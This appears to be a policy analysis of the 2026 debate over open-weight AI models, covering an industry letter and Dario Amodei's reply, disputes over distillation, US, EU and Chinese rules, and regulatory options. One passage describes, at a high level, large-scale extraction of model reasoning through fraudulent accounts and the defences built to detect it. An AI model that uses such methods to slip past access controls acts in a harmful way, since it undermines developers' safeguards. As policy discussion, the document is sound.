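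The letter's signatories argue that open weights give startups, universities and public institutions access to advanced AI without the cost of training a model or paying top prices for every task. They say open weights also create competition among developers, chip makers and cloud companies, and let customers keep control of their data. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the advanced AI attackers use. They add that many outsiders can examine an open model and find its weaknesses, whereas a closed model may fail in ways that nobody outside the company can detect. They ask the government to provide shared data and testing tools, to give startups and researchers more computing power, and to avoid premature restrictions.

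The signatories also admit that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They say a ban would be the wrong response, but the admission weakens their argument about scrutiny, because when outsiders find a flaw, the developer cannot fix it in copies already released.

Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*. By August 3, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) listed more than 270 names, including Amazon, OpenClaw, Ollama and DoorDash. Anthropic had not signed by July 27 and was still not on the August list. It was the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026).

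In a July 27 reply published by Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for war or repression. Publishing the weights doesn't change that risk, and the most dangerous model might be one that a government kept secret.

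Amodei's second fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may be riskier than closed models in this respect, because guardrails are hard to apply and nobody can withdraw a release. But a ban on use by American businesses would not help, since the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Restricting Airbnb's use of these models, for example, would not have stopped the attacker who, according to reports cited by the House committees, broke into several South Korean financial institutions this autumn with an open source hacking tool and a DeepSeek model.

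Amodei instead proposes keeping advanced chips from China, acting against large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

The two sides disagree most directly about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. The letter's argument about defence concerns cybersecurity, where people can repair flaws within days and Hugging Face did need a model it could run itself. Amodei's counterexample is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from easily obtained materials, while vaccines and other defences take years. Both could be right about their own examples. If so, a rule based on what each model can do makes more sense than a single rule for all open-weight models. Amodei wants tests before release to settle the question. The letter also calls for rigorous testing but does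 not ask for the law to require it.

Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips no matter who makes the model. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Meta had released Muse Spark without weights that spring. Replit, which builds a coding service on other companies' models, welcomed the pressure on prices. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, suggests that OpenAI may have feared government control over which models companies can offer. OpenAI had already been required to work closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol.

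Anthropic sells closed models, and chip controls and action against distillation would hold back some of its cheapest competitors. If sincere, its position on a ban runs against its commercial interest. The New York Times reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals, and an unnamed source told Axios that every few months the leading AI labs or their allies brought the administration an idea for banning open models. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, publicly made a similar accusation. Anthropic's denial covers a ban, while "restrictions" could include measures it openly supports, so the Times' report and the denial may both be accurate. The unnamed source's account is harder to reconcile with the denial, unless the source meant other companies.

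### The dispute over distillation

The letter also defends distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as a common and legitimate technique. In April the president's chief science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, as PBS News (2026) reported. In July he accused Moonshot of doing this to Anthropic's Fable.

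Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that officials were trying to distinguish distillation they consider normal, which is small in scale or authorised, from distillation they consider theft, which a company does on a large scale through fraudulent accounts or by evading access controls. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" for theft.

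Bessent also said that officials had found watermarks from American models in Chinese systems. If so, the training data probably included some American output. The developers may not have collected it deliberately, because the public web contains a lot of text from American models. The watermarks also would not show how much of a model's ability came from that output. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

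The remedy proposed in the letter is nearly the same as Amodei's. Both proposals call for targeted legal measures against improper extraction, with no general restriction on the technique. A general restriction would also hurt American developers such as Ai2 and Thinking Machines, which have trained models on the outputs of Chinese ones.

Companies have not waited for the law. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) summarises new defences that Anthropic announced in October. Customers can no longer alter earlier parts of a conversation in ways that expose the model's reasoning, and older Claude models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. When a detection system finds bulk extraction, Anthropic cuts quotas, closes accounts or charges for requests that return nothing useful. The company reports that it banned tens of thousands of accounts and cut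 the amount of reasoning others could extract by 90% to 99%, with a false alarm rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to accounts, up to 1,000 in every million honest customers could be wrongly flagged.

These defences don't affect models that people have already downloaded, but they could affect what people can run next year. Amodei argues that Chinese developers stay within a few months of the best American models because of distillation. If he is right, the defences should widen that gap. Kimi K3.1 Pro doesn't test this, because Moonshot announced it in October and must have done most of the training before the new defences.

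### The rules in force, and the bills that are not

**US federal rules** contain no general requirement to test or license a model before release. *Executive Order 14409* of June 2 (Federal Register, 2026) led to a programme in which the government can test models with advanced hacking abilities for up to 30 days before their wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order states that it creates no mandatory licensing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Testing before release matters most for open-weight models, but the White House told developers in early August that the programme would not include them.

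The senators who wrote about Anthropic's suspension want Congress to replace such arrangements with a public legal framework. They warn that sudden, unexplained restrictions on American models give customers a reason to choose Chinese ones.

Several proposals were pending in the autumn:

| Proposal | What it would do | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 1651 | Stop the Defense Department from using models from at least ten Chinese companies, or derivatives of them | Committee version, mid-October |
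| China FIREWALL Act | Stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them | Introduced in the House, October 1 |
| Bill on American open models | Promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones | Advancing in Congress, early September |
| Disclosure plan | Make companies state publicly that they use Chinese models | Under discussion, November 20 |

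The House had passed its own version of the defence bill by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes the bill on American models. The two procurement proposals would affect government suppliers far more than anyone running an agent at home.

**US state law** focuses on the largest developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that train a model using more than 10^26 operations. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, whether or not they release weights. Training Inkling took roughly 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the threshold. New York has passed a similar law, due to take effect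 in 2027. Congress could override such laws, and a bipartisan draft from June would temporarily override some of them.

**The European Union's AI Act** requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, inform companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts models under a free and open-source licence from the first two duties. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a licence does not qualify if it requires large users to obtain separate permission. According to the House committees, some new Chinese licences have this requirement.

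The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 operations. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Inkling is just over the threshold. By the same rule of thumb, a 27-billion-parameter model would reach it only after training on about 62 trillion tokens (10^25 ÷ (6 × 27 billion)), well above the 45 trillion used to train Inkling. The strictest duties therefore apply to the largest open models but probably not to most of those that fit on a home computer.

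The Act imposes few duties on people downstream of a model's developer. It puts none on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, and it exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are put to a use it specifically regulates. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that retrains a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. SERA's 40 days on one graphics card are far below that threshold. The Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models began in August 2026.

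**China's 2023 rules on generative AI** cover services for the public in mainland China. They apply to a company that sells an OpenClaw-based agent to Chinese consumers, but not to an organisation that runs a model only for itself. Zheng and colleagues report that China's national computer emergency team issued an alert about serious security risks in OpenClaw. The alert does not forbid anyone to use the program.

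The Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in other countries published joint guidance on AI agents in 2026. Zheng and colleagues report that the guidance classes autonomous agent frameworks as critical attack vectors. It is not legally binding, but it could matter in court if a company had ignored it before an accident.

In all these places, someone who downloads a small model and runs an agent for personal use has almost no AI-specific duties, but ordinary laws on fraud, hacking and privacy still apply.

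### What each option would change

| Option | Effect on models that run locally | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can stop or change a release | Foreign developers who refuse; abilities people discover later |
| Staged release | Gives defenders time before the weights are public | Anything discovered after the last stage |
| Liability | Makes developers and businesses more careful | Anonymous users, and users abroad |
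| Licensing of hosts | Makes weights and large servers harder to get | Existing copies and home computers |
| Identity for agents | Lets services refuse agents with no known owner | Attacks that need no account |
| Bans by country of origin | Stops law-abiding businesses from using the models | Criminals, and derivatives under new names |

Bans on models from particular countries are the easiest of these measures to announce but among the hardest to enforce. Uko (2026) noted in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* that downloadable weights could make such a ban nearly impossible to enforce.

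The definition of a derivative is also a problem. The Senate's section 1651 covers models substantially derived from a restricted one, including by fine-tuning, quantization or distillation. SERA would surely count, since it started from Qwen and learned from GLM. Inkling might count, depending on what "substantially" means for data used in the last phase of training. A broad definition would also rule out many of the American alternatives, since many of the large ones are adapted from Chinese models.

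Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports that the House committees compare Chinese models with Huawei equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American phone networks. The comparison is fair as a warning against waiting, since DoorDash thinks one of its Chinese models would take six months to replace. It is weaker on spying, because the committees accept that running a model on American servers greatly reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argues against both a ban and ignoring the risks. That seems sensible, because the case for keeping a Chinese model out of a weapons system is much stronger than for keeping one out of a restaurant app.

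Licensing hosts could work for the largest models, which need servers that few people own. A licensed cloud company might have to check who its customers are and respond to reports of abuse. Licensing would have less effect as smaller models improve, and customers could move to hosts in other countries.

Liability depends on finding someone to sue, so a plaintiff could sue Airbnb or Amazon but not the anonymous operator of a Hermes agent. If developers were liable for whatever others did with their weights, American companies might stop publishing weights while Chinese companies, which are harder to sue in American courts, continued. Holding the business that deploys an agent liable avoids this problem, and that business also controls the agent's permissions.

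Testing and staged release are the only options here that apply before anyone can run a model privately, and they work best together. Moonshot's staged release of Kimi K3 gave the British and American institutes at most 11 days to test it. A legal minimum of 30 days, the limit in the American programme, would have allowed more thorough testing. Cairncross objects that regulation would be out of date within 48 hours. That is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but a law could require testing and let an agency choose the tests.

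Moonshot cooperated voluntarily, and American law could not have made it wait. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation against biological weapons because it also has an interest in preventing them.

Identity checks for agents apply after the model is running. An agent would carry a credential linking it to a responsible person or company, and a bank or mail service could turn away agents without one. This would work equally well for Claude and for a Qwen model on a laptop. But an agent that controls a browser with its owner's password can pass for its owner, so services would also need ways to recognise unidentified agents. Strict checks would burden people who don't use agents and take away some of the privacy that leads many people to run models at home.
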